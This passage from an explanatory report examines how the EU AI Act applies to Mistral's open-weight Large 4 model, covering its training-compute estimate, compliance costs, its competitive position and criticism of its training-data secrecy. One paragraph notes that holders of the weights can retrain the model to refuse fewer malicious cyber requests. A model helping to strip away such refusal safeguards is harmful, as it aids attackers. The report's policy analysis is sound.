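The amount of training text gives a second estimate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. With 49 billion active parameters, Large 4 would reach 10²⁵ operations after 34 trillion tokens. Mistral has not published its total, but Alibaba used about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Mistral also trained Large 4 for three more weeks after the preview, which adds to the total. The model is more likely than not above the threshold.

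Open weights make the duty to reduce risks harder to fulfil. According to Cornelißen, Mistral has acknowledged that Large 4 could make cyberattacks easier and plans to improve its safeguards over the coming months. Mistral can update the model for everyone who uses it on Mistral's servers, but users who have downloaded the weights get the improvement only if they download the new version, which an attacker has no reason to do. In Mistral's tests, the current version refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but someone with the weights can retrain the model to refuse fewer.

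As a precaution, Mistral spent about three weeks before the release testing the model with security companies, selected partners and state authorities. The testing probably also produced some of the evidence that the Act requires.

### Compliance as a cost and a selling point

If compliance took 25 employees at €200,000 each (invented numbers), it would cost €5 million a year, less than 1% of what Mistral might sell in 2026. Google could spread the same bill over far more revenue, so the rules are harder on Mistral relative to its size. Delay may be a bigger burden than staffing, because a developer that releases one large model a year can't easily hold it back for months of extra testing. Mensch evidently considered the Act a burden, because in July 2025 he joined dozens of European executives in asking the EU to pause parts of it for two years. That month, Mistral also agreed to sign the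 Commission's voluntary code of practice for complying with the rules.

The Act also makes help with compliance a selling point for Mistral. A bank that builds on a model needs documents from the model's developer, and it can demand them more easily from a company in Paris than from one in Beijing. Mistral's contracts for models on customers' own servers include terms on each side's responsibilities under AI laws, and its engineers can help with the paperwork. Mistral also faces less competition because some foreign developers have stayed out of the EU market. IntuitionLabs notes that Meta's licence for Llama 4 excludes companies based in the EU.

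This advantage is probably small. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the same code of practice, and their customers can ask for the same documents. A Chinese developer that releases a model below the threshold under a plain MIT licence has fewer duties than Mistral has for Large 4. The EU would also find it harder to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in Europe.

Mistral's secrecy about its training data weakens its claim to be more transparent. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused the company of "open-washing" when it released Large 3, because nobody can properly test a model's compliance without documented data. Mistral says Large 4 has a "clear lineage from inception to release", but a customer worried about copyright would need to see what was in the training data to check this claim.
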